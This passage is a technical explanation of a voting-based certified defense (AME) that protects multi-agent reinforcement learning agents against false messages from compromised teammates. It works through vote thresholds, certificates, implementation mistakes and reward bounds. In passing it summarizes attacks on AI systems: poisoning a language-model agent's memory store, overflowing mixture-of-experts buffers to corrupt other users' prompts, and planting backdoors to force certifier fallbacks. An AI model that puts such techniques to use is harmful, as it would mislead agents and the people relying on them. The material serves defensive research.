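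Subsets should be the same size in training and in deployment. A basic network has a fixed number of inputs, so a policy trained on pairs can't take three messages as input. A network that accepts any number of messages could process three, but it wouldn't have been trained on that many. Levine and Feizi likewise kept the same number of pixels in both phases of their image defense.

The training reward can be a poor predictor of how well the vote will work. When only one of eight teammates has seen the food, the random pair of messages used in training includes its report a quarter of the time, so the agent heads for the food on about a quarter of its steps and may well get there. In the vote, the 21 pairs without the report can outvote the seven with it at every step, in which case the agent never sets off. Designers should therefore also test the voting policy on clean messages.

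### Voting after deployment

At each step in deployment, the receiving agent does the following:

1. It receives n messages, of which up to C may be false, and updates its history.
2. It runs the base policy on every subset of k messages, with the same history each time.
3. If the actions are discrete, it takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, it takes the median of each coordinate separately.

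Taking the vote requires 28 runs of the policy per step in FoodCollector and 36 in InventoryManager. These runs take little compute because the networks have only two hidden layers of 64 units each.

One network is enough because each vote comes from running it on a different subset of messages. Some related defenses need many networks because the attacker corrupts the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training examples into separate parts and trains one classifier on each, so that a false example can affect only one vote. AME's attacker cannot interfere with training, so extra networks would add computation without strengthening the proof.

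When agents answer in sentences, a false answer can win a count of identical strings even if most answers are honest. In the memory defense that Sharma tested, false memories tended to produce the same sentence each time, while honest answers varied in wording. If two runs return the same false sentence and three return differently worded honest ones, the false answer wins by two votes to one. In one pass over 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 14 when Sharma counted strings. It succeeded on only 2 when the language model first labeled each answer as correct, malicious or neither in a separate step, and Sharma counted the labels. Over many repetitions, the success rate with labels settled at 38%, so the single pass overstated the improvement. The model must also label one answer at a time, or a false answer could affect the label of an honest one.

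### One decision written out

Suppose five teammates report where the food is, in steps east and north of the receiving agent. A reports (6, 2), B (7, 3), C (4, 2), D (2, 5) and E (6, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, the base policy in this example is a simple rule that adds the two reports in a pair and moves in the direction of the larger total. The pair AB gives (13, 5), so the agent moves east.

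The table shows all ten pairs, first with honest reports and then with two different lies from E.

| Pair | All honest | E reports (−50, 0) | E reports (0, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (13, 5) east | east | east |
| AC | (10, 4) east | east | east |
| AD | (8, 7) east | east | east |
| BC | (11, 5) east | east | east |
| BD | (9, 8) east | east | east |
| CD | (6, 7) north | north | north |
| AE | (12, 3) east | (−44, 2) west | (6, 52) north |
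| BE | (13, 4) east | (−43, 3) west | (7, 53) north |
| CE | (10, 3) east | (−46, 2) west | (4, 52) north |
| DE | (8, 6) east | (−48, 5) west | (2, 55) north |
| Votes | east 9, north 1 | east 5, west 4, north 1 | east 5, north 5 |

When E claims that the food is 50 steps to the west, all four pairs that include E vote west, but east still wins with five votes. An undefended agent that added up all five reports would get (−31, 12) and walk west.

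The second lie is more effective because it supports an action that already has a vote. The four tainted pairs vote north along with CD, which ties north with east. Both actions have more votes than the four that E can influence, so at least one clean pair supports each of them. The attacker may therefore be able to make the agent go north, but can't make it go west.

The designer has to decide in advance how to break such a tie. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and return the tied answer with the lower number. The same rule works here, and the designer can give the lowest number to the least harmful action, such as standing still. A random choice would be just as safe in this example, but the agent might then act differently on identical messages, which makes debugging harder and stronger certificates harder to obtain.

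If the agent chooses a target point instead of a direction, it can average each pair of reports and take the median of the averages. With honest reports, the median is 5 steps east and 2.5 north. After the first lie, the two middle values for the east coordinate are 3 (from CD) and 4 (from AD), so the median is 3.5, while the north coordinate stays at 2.5. No pair averages to (3.5, 2.5), which can happen whenever the agent takes the median of each coordinate separately. With an even number of subsets, some software returns the midpoint of the two middle values and some returns the lower one. Either works if most subsets are clean, because both middle values then lie within the range of the clean results.

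### Why each subset needs one fixed action

The proof assumes that the base policy always chooses the same action for the same history and subset. PPO doesn't produce such a policy by default, because its network assigns a probability to each action and the agent samples an action according to those probabilities, which helps it explore during training.

If the agent keeps sampling its actions at random after deployment, the guarantee still holds but rules nothing out. The guarantee is that the chosen action belongs to the benign action set, which contains every action that the base policy would choose on some clean subset. A PPO network for discrete actions gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the set contains every action. Random sampling can also make the votes of clean subsets differ before and after an attack for reasons unrelated to the attack.

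The simplest remedy is to take the most likely action on each subset, or the peak of the distribution if actions are continuous. QMIX agents need no change because they already pick the action with the highest value. However, some policies rely on random moves, for example to get around an obstacle, and an agent with such a policy can get stuck if it always takes the most likely action.

The alternative is to keep sampling but fix the random numbers. Each subset needs its own seed, which the program can compute from the step number and the senders' ID numbers. Sharing a single stream of random numbers across all subsets is risky. Some sampling methods use more random numbers for some distributions than for others, so a false message in one subset could shift the numbers a later, clean subset receives. The seeds don't have to be secret, since the proof already allows for an attacker who knows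 everything about the agent.

The order of the messages may also change which action the network chooses. The agent should therefore always present a subset in the same order, such as by sender number.

A large language model can give different outputs for the same input even without deliberate sampling. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the main cause is the changing load on the server. The server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size can slightly alter the results. If an agent uses such a model as its base policy, other people's requests might change one of its votes.

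### Senders that differ or stay silent

Sun and colleagues assume that all messages have the same format and that the policy can treat them as interchangeable. This makes learning easier because the network doesn't have to learn separately how to use each sender's message. When they shuffled the messages for undefended agents in FoodCollector, training took half as many steps, although shuffling did not help in InventoryManager. AME's random subsets have the same effect as shuffling.

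They suggest that the method can also handle senders with different formats, but they did not test this. One way is to use the approach from randomized ablation, where the network has a fixed slot for every sender and a special code that no real message can contain fills the slots outside the subset. Each message's slot then identifies its sender, but the network's input is as large as it would be without the defense.

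The count stays the same, because it doesn't matter which C senders are corrupt. But small subsets may be less useful. If one sender knows the map and another knows the agent's position, only one of the 28 pairs contains both. Any rule that restricts which subsets are used needs its own count. For example, suppose four senders know the map, four know the position, and only pairs with one sender of each kind are used. This gives 16 pairs. If the attacker corrupts two senders of the same kind, only 8 of the 16 are clean, which is not a majority, whereas 15 of all 28 pairs would be clean.

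Silent senders raise a similar problem, because leaving them out lowers n while C stays the same, just as discarding an honest sender by mistake does. It is safer to keep n fixed and treat silence as a message that reads "nothing to report". If the attacker has blocked the sender, that silence counts as one of the C corrupted messages. Training must then include silences so that the policy learns to handle them. When five of eight senders are silent, 10 of the 28 pairs contain no report, and for those pairs the policy has to rely on its own observations.

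FoodCollector agents fill such gaps with the last message each teammate sent, but a false message can then stay in memory after the attack ends.

### Mistakes that break the count

A program can form its subsets correctly and still let false messages influence every vote, most directly when part of the network processes the full list. An attention layer, which lets each message's encoding depend on the others, is harmless within a subset, but if it runs on all n messages before the agent forms the subsets, a single false message can alter every encoding and therefore every vote. Giving the policy an average over all messages as an extra input causes the same problem. The program should therefore select each subset before processing its messages. Parts that run only during training, such as the network PPO uses to estimate future reward, can use all the messages.

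Normalization can cause the same problem less visibly. Some networks contain batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides by a standard deviation. A deployed network normally uses a mean and deviation stored during training. If it instead recomputes them from the current batch, and all 28 subsets run as one batch, as is natural, the tainted subsets affect the clean ones. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) traces attacks on image classifiers to these shared statistics.

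The effect can be large. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that adapt to each batch in this way. By making 5% of the images in a batch malicious, they could get an unaltered image misclassified with a label of their choice more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise and blur. In FoodCollector, two false messages taint 13 of the 28 subsets, or 46% of the batch.

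Sun and colleagues also normalized observations during training using a running average and standard deviation. If a designer normalizes messages this way too and keeps updating both statistics after deployment, false messages gradually change how the policy processes true ones. The designer should freeze both statistics when training ends.

Large models with a mixture-of-experts design have another such channel. They send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, and some versions limit how much each part can process per batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, filled one of these parts with malicious inputs so that it dropped a piece of someone else's prompt. The model's most likely answer to 1 + 1 changed from 2 to 1. The researchers had to add a tight limit to the model, because the attack failed on the standard version,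 which has no limit.

Finally, each sender must have exactly one slot. Suppose an agent stores the last eight messages regardless of who sent them. If two corrupted senders each transmit twice, they fill four of the eight slots, and only 6 of the 28 pairs are clean. Keeping one slot per sender prevents this if the agent can reliably tell senders apart, which requires some form of authentication. A sender number written in the message is not enough, because an attacker can write any number.

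Sharma cryptographically signs every stored memory. This stopped all the tested attacks by outsiders who wrote directly to the store. But a legitimate user can add several signed entries, and the vote counts each one separately. When 3 of 13 entries were false, the attack succeeded 93% of the time.

A simple test catches many of these mistakes. The tester replaces one sender's message with extreme values, reruns the vote with the same history, and compares the results for every subset that leaves that sender out. With eight messages and k = 2, there are 21 such subsets. The network's raw outputs must match exactly for each one, because the chosen action could stay the same by luck. The tester repeats this for every sender, and for several senders at once. The test can still miss a leak that only certain messages trigger, such as an overflow in a mixture-of-experts model.

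## What the vote certifies about a single action

The vote gives the receiving agent the number of subsets that chose each action, but not which of those subsets were tainted by a false message. If the actions are discrete, the agent can compare the winning action's votes with the number of tainted subsets, which follows from n, k and C. If the winning action has more votes, the agent has an action certificate, which is a proof that the action belongs to the benign action set.

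### The vote threshold

Call the number of tainted subsets T. The proof is short:

1. Each subset has one vote, so at most T of the winner's votes come from tainted subsets.
2. If the winner has more than T votes, at least one of them comes from a clean subset.
3. The attacker has not touched the messages in that subset, and the base policy always chooses the same action for the same history and subset. It would therefore have chosen this action on this subset without an attack too.
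4. The winning action is therefore in the benign action set.

With n = 8, k = 2 and C = 2, 13 of the 28 subsets are tainted, and the attacker could control all 13 of their votes. The winning action must therefore exceed the vote threshold T = 13, so 14 votes are enough.

As Sun and colleagues point out, the agent can easily run this check at every step. The check needs only the vote count and a number the designer calculated in advance. It doesn't require knowing which agents are corrupted, or whether any are.

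Whether the check passes depends on how well the clean subsets agree. If the attacker gives its 13 votes to another action, the winner needs 14 of the 15 clean votes. Sun and colleagues suggest also running the check during training, and training the policy to raise the winning count. But passing with only 14 votes on clean messages isn't very reassuring, because an attacker could take away up to 13 of them. If an action gets 27 of the 28 votes on clean messages, at least 14 remain whatever the attacker does.

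### What a passed check leaves open

Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle and can turn left, turn right or go straight on. Of the 15 votes from clean pairs of messages, eight are for turning left and seven are for turning right. The attacker controls the other 13 votes.

| The attacker backs | Left | Right | Straight on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 21 | 7 | 0 | left wins and passes |
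| Right | 8 | 20 | 0 | right wins and passes |
| Straight on | 8 | 7 | 13 | straight on wins but fails |

The check catches the attempt to drive the robot into the obstacle. But the attacker can still decide which way the robot turns, and either turn comes with a valid certificate. This is harmless if both ways around the obstacle are equally good, but harmful if the attacker is waiting on the right.

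With only two possible actions, the check always passes in this setting because one action always gets at least 14 of the 28 votes, so a pass means little by itself. If all 15 clean subsets choose left, right cannot win, but if they are divided, the attacker may be able to make either action win.

A single clean vote can also be enough for a bad action to pass. Suppose 13 of the clean pairs choose left, one chooses right, and one, which happens to combine two unhelpful messages, chooses straight on. If the attacker adds its 13 votes to straight on, that action beats left by 14 to 13 and passes.

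Sun and colleagues regard benign actions as good because a well-trained policy is likely to take them when nobody is attacking. That is true on average, but an attacker can pick an action the policy rarely takes, and can do so every time. In training, an action that only one pair in 28 supports comes up once in 28 such situations, and the agent can often recover from it.

The winner's vote count tells us more than whether the check passed. If the winner has u votes, at least u − 13 of them come from clean subsets. In the table's first row, left has 21 votes, so at least eight of the 15 clean subsets support it, and it would win a vote among the clean subsets alone. A designer could require 21 votes for risky actions, but the check would then fail more often.

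### Proving that the attack changed nothing

A same-action certificate solves the problem in the left-or-right example, because it proves that the attack did not change the chosen action. As with images in randomized ablation, the attack can take at most T votes from the leading action and give at most T to the runner-up. If the leading action is ahead by more than 2T votes with the received messages, it would therefore also have won with the true messages.

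In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) apply this rule to policies that learn from recorded experience, some of which an attacker may have falsified. They divide the recordings among up to 50 policies and let them vote. Adding or removing one recording affects at most one vote, so the winning action stays the same after K such changes if it led by more than 2K votes. They want this guarantee mainly for critical moments, such as braking for pedestrians.

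A single false message can change several votes, because each message appears in several subsets. With pairs of messages, two false ones can change 13 of the 28 votes, so the leader needs a gap of more than 26. Only a unanimous vote meets this requirement. If the vote is 27 to 1, the gap is exactly 26, and an attacker who corrupts two senders outside the dissenting pair can force a tie at 14. The original winner then wins only if the tie-breaking rule favors it.

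If each subset holds a single message, two false messages affect only two of the eight votes. The gap must then exceed four, so a vote of 7 to 1 qualifies. The table compares the two certificates for eight messages, and its last column gives the closest two-way vote that still qualifies.

| False messages, C | Subset size, k | Tainted subsets | Votes needed for an action certificate | Closest vote with a same-action certificate |
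|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 8 | 2 | 6 to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 of 28 | 8 | 22 to 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 21 of 56 | 22 | 50 to 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 of 8 | 3 | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 of 28 | 14 | 28 to 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 36 of 56 | 37 | none |

Both thresholds rise with k, but the best subset size still differs between the two certificates. An action certificate is only as good as the actions in the benign set, and a policy that receives two messages usually chooses better actions than one that receives a single message. With C = 2, moving from k = 1 to k = 2 raises the required share of the votes from 38% to 50%, which is often worth accepting for better actions.

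The same change raises the requirement for the same-action certificate from a 7-to-1 vote to a unanimous one. A single pair with an unusual combination of honest messages is enough to break that unanimity. A designer who wants this certificate against two false messages will in practice have to use k = 1.

As with classifiers, a stable decision can still be a bad one. If k = 1 and only one of eight teammates has seen the food, the other seven messages may all lead the agent to search in the same wrong direction. The agent then moves away from the food, even though the 7 to 1 vote means it can prove that no two false messages changed its decision.

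An attacker can also prevent this certificate fairly easily. Even if all clean subsets agree, the attacker can make every tainted subset vote for the same rival action. The gap is then the number of clean subsets minus T, which exceeds 2T only if more than three quarters of all subsets are clean. With eight messages, that happens only for C = 1 and k = 1. For C = 2 with single messages, and for C = 1 with pairs, exactly three quarters of the subsets are clean, which is not enough.

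When the gap is too small, the agent can still narrow down what the attack might have done. Wu and colleagues give an exact rule for listing every action that could win if a given number of votes changed, and it carries over directly to k = 1, where each false message changes one vote. Suppose left beats right by 5 to 3 and two messages may be false. The true messages might have favored right, but they can't have favored an action that received no votes, because it could have had at most two votes while left would have kept at least three.

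### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, the guarantee depends on the clean-majority condition, which is that more than half of all subsets are clean. The agent takes the median of each coordinate, and under this condition the median lies between two values that clean subsets produced.

To see why, let h be the highest value of a single coordinate, such as a steering angle, on any clean subset. More than half of the results are clean, so more than half are at most h. When the agent sorts all the results, the middle one, or both middle ones if the number is even, must therefore be at most h. With 28 subsets, for example, at least 15 results are at most h, which includes the two middle ones, the 14th and 15th. By the same argument in reverse, the median is no lower than the lowest clean value.

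With or without an attack, the median action lies within the range of the clean results, so an attack can't move it by more than the width of that range.

The condition depends only on n, k and C, so the agent doesn't have to check anything at each step, but it also gets no warning when the clean results disagree.

Suppose the robot is again facing its obstacle, but steering is now a number from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). Eight clean subsets produce −1, seven produce +1, and the attacker makes all 13 tainted subsets produce 0. In sorted order, −1 fills places 1 to 8, 0 fills places 9 to 21, and +1 fills the rest. The median is 0, so the robot drives straight at the obstacle, although the action from every clean subset would have steered around it. The certificate is still valid because 0 lies between −1 and +1. With discrete actions, the same 13 votes also won, but the result failed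 the check.

This can happen without an attacker. If 28 honest results split evenly between −1 and +1, software that takes the midpoint of the two middle values returns 0, while software that takes the lower one returns −1, and the robot turns left.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately causes a similar problem when an action has several parts. In InventoryManager, a distributor might need to order 100 units of whichever of three products is running out. Suppose each product is the only one ordered in a third of the subsets. For each product, two thirds of the results are then zero, so the median order is zero for all three. The distributor orders nothing, even though no subset led to that action and every coordinate is within the benign range.

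Sun and colleagues reply that actions within the range are usually safe when the benign actions lie close together. If an agent would drive at 40 mph based on some clean subsets and at 50 based on others, 45 is safe too. They make the same case for a seller setting a price and a robot moving its joints, but concede that in extreme cases the range can contain an unsafe action.

Their reply is convincing when the danger lies at the extremes. For example, if every clean result is below the speed limit, so is the median. The reply doesn't help when the danger lies between two good options, as it does for a vehicle whenever something is in the way. A designer can handle this by having the agent first vote on which side to take, as a discrete action with its own check, and then use the median only to decide how sharply to turn.

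The agent can't see the benign range, because it doesn't know which results are clean. However, it can calculate limits on what the median would have been without the attack. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) do this for models with falsified training data, and they note that their approach also suits other voting defenses. They pick a limit and treat each result as a vote for "within the limit" or "above it". For an odd number of results, the median stays within the limit as long as the number of replaced results is no larger than

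(results within the limit) − (half the number of results, rounded up).

With nine messages and k = 1, suppose that seven of the nine results are 50 mph or less. Replacing any two results leaves at least five at 50 or less, so the median stays at 50 or less. Therefore, even if two of the messages are false, the true messages would not have led the agent to drive faster than 50. With pairs, two false messages can affect 15 of the 36 results, and the same conclusion requires 34 results to be 50 or less. As with discrete actions, small subsets make it much easier to prove that an attack changed little.

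### When the check fails

The check can fail without an attack, because honest votes can scatter too. The winning action may also still be good, since the threshold allows for an attacker who controls every tainted vote. The agent can follow the vote anyway, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments this worked well even where the conditions did not hold. But it then acts without a proof, which may be unacceptable when a mistake is dangerous.

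The agent can first check which senders are in the subsets that voted for each action. The threshold of 13 assumes the worst case, in which every subset that voted for the action contains at least one of the same two senders. Straight on fits this case in the robot's vote of 13, 8 and 7. If senders A to F are honest and G and H are corrupted, each of the 13 pairs that voted for straight on includes G or H.

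Suppose that the eight votes for left include the pairs AB, CD and EF. These pairs have no sender in common, so two corrupted senders can taint at most two of them, leaving at least one clean. Left is therefore in the benign action set even though it has only eight votes. The agent can reject going straight on and turn left with a certificate.

More generally, an action is in the benign set if every group of C senders is absent from at least one subset that chose it. With eight senders and C = 2, the agent only has to check 28 pairs of senders, without running the policy again. Hammoudeh and Lowd face a similar problem with models that share training data. They prove that finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in general as the problem grows, but a small team has few enough groups to check them all. Some votes will still fail because the clean votes are too scattered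 for any action to qualify.

If the agent has policies trained for other subset sizes, it can also vote again with a different k. Sun and colleagues recommend a smaller k for more protection but a larger one when the winner has too few votes. The two suggestions differ because they address different causes of failure.

A smaller k lowers the share of votes the winner needs. At k = 2, a winner with 12 of 28 votes falls short of the required 14. At k = 1, a similar share would be three or four votes out of eight, and three are enough. A smaller k is the better choice when the votes agree fairly well but the attacker can reach too many of the subsets.

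A larger k raises the threshold, but it can raise agreement by more. Suppose eight noisy messages, taken one at a time, lead to four different actions with two votes each, so none reaches the three needed. A policy that can combine two messages may choose the same action for most of the pairs. But this benefit ends at the clean-majority limit. With k = 3 and C = 2, an action needs 37 votes and there are only 20 clean subsets, so the check can pass only if many tainted subsets also vote for that action. That may happen if the attack is weak, but a capable attacker can always prevent it.

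Trying several values of k does not weaken the proof, because each passed check is valid by itself. It only means that the action may come from the benign set of any policy tried.

Wu and colleagues also tried handling close votes by counting the votes from several recent steps together, on the assumption that the right action often stays the same for a while. This made decisions more stable in the Atari game Freeway, where the assumption holds, but voting on one step at a time often worked better in Breakout and a highway driving task, where it doesn't. If an agent pooled its votes over messages this way, a passed check would prove only that some clean subset supported the action at some recent step, and the action could be out of date by now.

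The agent can also ignore its messages for a step and use a policy trained only on its own observations. No current message can then mislead it, but it gives up the benefit of communication, which was large in FoodCollector.

Finally, the agent can stop. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) build this option into a voting protocol for committees of language models. Each round ends with an agreement on meaning, an agreement on the verdict alone, or an explicit abort, so nobody can mistake a failed round for a decision. Stopping does little harm when a committee can meet again or ask a person. But a FoodCollector agent loses reward while it waits, and a car that stops on a highway may cause an accident.

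An attacker can also trigger a fallback on purpose. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed this in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, using classifiers that switch to a fallback whenever they cannot certify a prediction. Falsifying 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points on inputs containing their trigger, so the system used its fallback for almost all of them.

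AME's attacker can't alter the training data, but it may not need to in order to make the basic check fail. Two corrupted senders can do so whenever fewer than 14 of the 15 clean subsets agree, provided that they can steer their 13 votes to an action that no clean subset chose. Checking which senders support each action makes this harder, because the attacker can't remove clean votes. Even so, the designer should assume that an attacker can keep the agent in its fallback for a whole episode. Standing still may be disastrous when two hundred checks fail in a row, even if it is a sensible response to one failure.

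## From one certified action to a whole episode

An agent can fail at its task even if every action it takes is certified. Sun and colleagues therefore also prove two reward certificates, which are lower bounds on the reward of a whole episode under attack. For discrete actions, the bound is the reward of the base policy's worst possible run without an attack. For continuous actions, it is the base policy's average reward minus a penalty.

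### Discrete actions: the worst run on clean subsets

If the winning action exceeds the vote threshold at every step of an attacked episode, the total reward has a lower bound. This bound is the lowest total that the base policy could get without an attack when, as in training, it acts on one random subset of true messages per step.

The proof matches the attacked episode with a clean one. Because the check passed at the first step, some clean subset leads the base policy to the same action. The base policy could have drawn that subset, and the world could then have changed in the same way. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The attacked episode is therefore one of the base policy's possible clean runs, so its reward can't be lower than that of the worst clean run.

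That worst run can score far below the average. FoodCollector has a large round obstacle in the middle of the arena. Suppose the agent's food lies behind it, ten steps away around either side. Near the middle, half of the message pairs lead the agent left and half lead it right, but once it is three steps to one side, every pair leads it around that side. Without an attack, the base policy wanders for about nine steps on average before it commits to a side, then reaches the food, and loses about 10 points in total.

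When the clean pairs split eight to seven, an attacker with the other 13 votes can get either a left or a right turn certified. If it votes left at one step and right at the next, and keeps alternating, the agent moves back and forth in front of the obstacle for all 200 steps and loses 100 points. In effect, the attacker can make the agent follow the worst clean subset at each step.

Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the floor by running the base policy during training. In this example, that estimate would be badly wrong. The chance that random subsets keep the agent near the middle for 200 steps is less than one in a trillion, and training in FoodCollector covers only about 10,000 episodes. A designer could instead train an adversary to minimize reward by picking the clean subset at each step, but this would show only that the floor is no higher than the reward in the worst run found.

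The floor can also be too low, because it includes runs that no attacker could cause. If 27 pairs vote for one action and one pair votes for driving into poison, the worst clean run takes that one pair's action. An attacker with 13 votes can't make that action win if ties go to the safer action.

A search can exclude such runs. In COPA, where the attacker falsifies training data, Wu and colleagues start from the first state and list every action that could win the vote under attack. They follow each of these actions to the next state and repeat. The lowest total reward among all the resulting runs is the certified floor. A designer could run the same kind of search for AME in a simulator, where the true messages are known. For each choice of two corrupted senders, the designer would keep the 15 clean votes, give the other 13 to one action, and check whether that action wins.

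This search assumes a deterministic environment, and it can become enormous. If two actions could win the vote at each of 200 steps, there are about 10^60 possible runs. The search is practical only if the votes are nearly unanimous at most steps or if many runs lead back to the same states.

The certificate also requires the check to pass at every step. If each check passes 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 13% of 200-step episodes pass them all. Sampling the subsets adds a further chance of error at each step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi raised the same objection to earlier defenses in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), arguing that a guarantee built from individual steps can become useless when one step fails.

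If the agent takes a fixed fallback action, such as standing still, whenever a check fails, every action comes either from a clean subset or from the fallback. The floor is then set by the worst run that mixes the two. This floor also covers episodes with failed checks, but the worst run may be one in which the agent stands still throughout.

### Continuous actions: a penalty for disagreement

When actions are continuous, the median may be an action that no clean subset produced, so the attacked episode need not match any clean run. Sun and colleagues instead bound how much this difference can affect the discounted reward, in which a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. The value of a policy in a given state is its expected total discounted reward from that state on.

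Three quantities enter the bound:

- ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the benign range in the same state.
- ε_P is the largest difference between the chances of reaching each next state after two such actions, added up over all next states. It lies between 0 and 2.
- V_max is the largest value, in absolute terms, that any policy has in any state.

If more than half of the subsets are clean, the voting policy's value under any attack is at least the base policy's value without one, minus

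(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

To derive the formula, let G be the largest gap between the two values in any state. Over one step, the immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The next states may also differ, which adds at most γ V_max ε_P to the gap. From any given next state onward, the gap is again at most G, which adds at most γG after discounting. So G ≤ ε_R + γ V_max ε_P + γG, which we then solve for G.

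This certificate needs no check at each step, and it starts from the base policy's average reward instead of its worst. But the penalty can be large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both ε_R and ε_P are 0.01. At γ = 0.9, V_max is 10 and the penalty is (0.01 + 0.09)/0.1 = 1, so the attacker can reduce the agent's total reward by at most 1 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, V_max is 100 and the penalty is (0.01 + 0.99)/0.01 = 100. This equals the maximum possible reward, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

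When ε_R and ε_P both equal ε, as here, the penalty is ε/(1 − γ) times the maximum reward. With γ = 0.99, both differences would have to be 0.001 to keep the penalty at 10% of that maximum.

When all rewards are positive, the proof can be tightened slightly by halving the transition term, because any probability an action adds to some next states must come from others. The penalty at γ = 0.99 then falls from 100 to 50.5, but at γ = 0.995 even the reduced penalty exceeds the maximum reward.

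A more serious problem is that ε_P is rarely as small as 0.01. If an agent's movements involve no randomness, two slightly different accelerations take it to different points. The two distributions over next states then don't overlap, so ε_P is 2 however close the points are. Even at γ = 0.9, the penalty would be about 180, while the maximum return is 10.

Random noise in the movements makes the outcomes overlap. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an ε_P of 0.01 means the effects of the two actions can differ by at most about one eightieth of the noise's standard deviation. The bound needs more than smoothness in the everyday sense, where similar actions have similar results, although Sun and colleagues describe it as suited to smooth environments. A proof based on the distance between next states would probably suit robots better.

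Both differences are also maxima over all states, so a single state in which the benign range runs from hard left to hard right, with an obstacle in between, can make the bound useless for the entire task. Sun and colleagues propose measuring the two quantities during training, and perhaps training the policy to reduce them. Measurement covers only the states the agent visited, so it gives an estimate rather than a proof.

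### One receiver among fixed teammates

Both certificates concern one receiving agent and assume the other agents follow fixed policies. Those agents may still react to events, but they must react as they would without an attack. If they keep learning after deployment, the base policy's earlier runs no longer show what could happen.

The assumption also fails if the attacker misleads several receivers at once. In FoodCollector, a misled teammate searches in the wrong place and then truthfully reports different things. The discrete proof extends to this case. If every agent's check passes at every step, the team's whole episode could have occurred with each agent following some clean subset. But the floor is then the worst run over all combinations of subsets, and nine agents with 28 pairs each have about ten trillion combinations at a single step. Honest agents that pass on false information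 they received are a separate problem.

### False messages in memory

The proofs also require the agent's own history to be clean, which holds if it contains only the agent's observations and actions. If it also contains received messages, false ones can accumulate there.

FoodCollector agents keep a list of the latest message from each teammate, so an attacker that switches senders at each step can plant false reports in the names of A and B, then C and D, and so on. Each false report stays in the list until the real teammate next finds the agent's food and reports it.

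| Steps of attack | False messages in the list | Clean pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |

The attacker corrupts at most two messages per step, but after two steps most pairs are tainted. The agent's check would still use the 13-vote threshold, so it could certify an action that only tainted pairs support.

An attacker that controls the same two teammates throughout can't do this, because it can only overwrite their two entries. The attackers that Sun and colleagues trained for FoodCollector seem to have been like this, since each based its false messages on its own observations. So their tests probably did not reveal the problem.

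A false message can affect a recurrent network even faster, because the network carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next. Sun and colleagues also tested AME on a task in which nine agents classify an MNIST handwritten digit. Each agent sees a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, moves around for five steps and exchanges messages with the others. The average of the messages feeds into the agent's recurrent network. If all the votes share one summary, a single false message at the first step can influence all 28 votes at the second, even if the attacker has stopped by then.

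Keeping received messages out of the agent's memory fully restores the count. The recurrent part of the network then processes only the agent's own observations, and the current messages enter after it. To avoid losing older reports, each sender can store its latest report and repeat it at every step. A message falsified in transit is then used for only one step, and at most C of the n messages in use are false. If the attacker has altered the report stored at the sender, that sender counts as corrupted until it replaces the report.

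Other repairs need a stronger assumption or a smaller k:

- If the agent uses messages from the last w steps, the designer can count wC false messages instead of C. With 29 messages and one false message per step, a memory of three steps lowers the largest allowed k from 14 to 5.
- If the attacker is limited to the same C senders for the whole episode, a list with one entry per sender never contains more than C false messages. This suits an attacker who has broken into particular machines better than one who intercepts wireless links.
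- A recurrent network can keep a separate summary for each subset and update it only with that subset's messages. This also requires the same C senders throughout. With eight messages and two corrupted senders, 15 of the 28 summaries then stay clean.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the attacker's total changes over the episode. Some of their agents act on the last five observations. The attacker can alter each observation once, when it first arrives. The alteration stays while the observation remains in memory, but the overall limit already accounts for it.

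### Other certificates for reinforcement learning

Most other certified methods protect an agent against small changes to its observations, usually measured by L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. In policy smoothing, introduced by Kumar and colleagues, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The attacker has a single L2 budget B for the whole episode and can save it for the moments that matter most.

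If the agent reaches a given total reward with probability p without an attack, it still does so under attack with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a 90% chance of winning can fall no lower than 61% when B equals σ, and no lower than 24% when B is twice σ.

This bounds the total reward directly, so the bound holds even if individual actions change under attack. In the game Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, Kumar and colleagues proved lower bounds that were higher than the reward undefended agents earned under attack. The Pong result is for a single round of about 100 steps, and they found that the certificates did not scale to a full game.

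*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker change every observation by up to ε. Over H steps, this amounts to an episode budget of ε√H, or about 14ε for 200 steps. CROP can certify single actions and bound the mean or a chosen percentile of the total reward. In deterministic environments, it can also search for the lowest possible total, as COPA later did. The search gave tight lower bounds for some agents in the game Freeway, but in Pong it worked only when ε was very small.

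For teams, the method closest to AME is in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022). The attacker can slightly change what every agent observes. Each agent takes the action it chooses most often over 10,000 noisy copies of its observation, and a search then finds a lower bound on the team's reward. In a task with four agents, one certified lower bound was 14, and an actual attack reduced the reward to 14.4. The bound was therefore nearly exact, but it covered only observation changes of at most 0.036.

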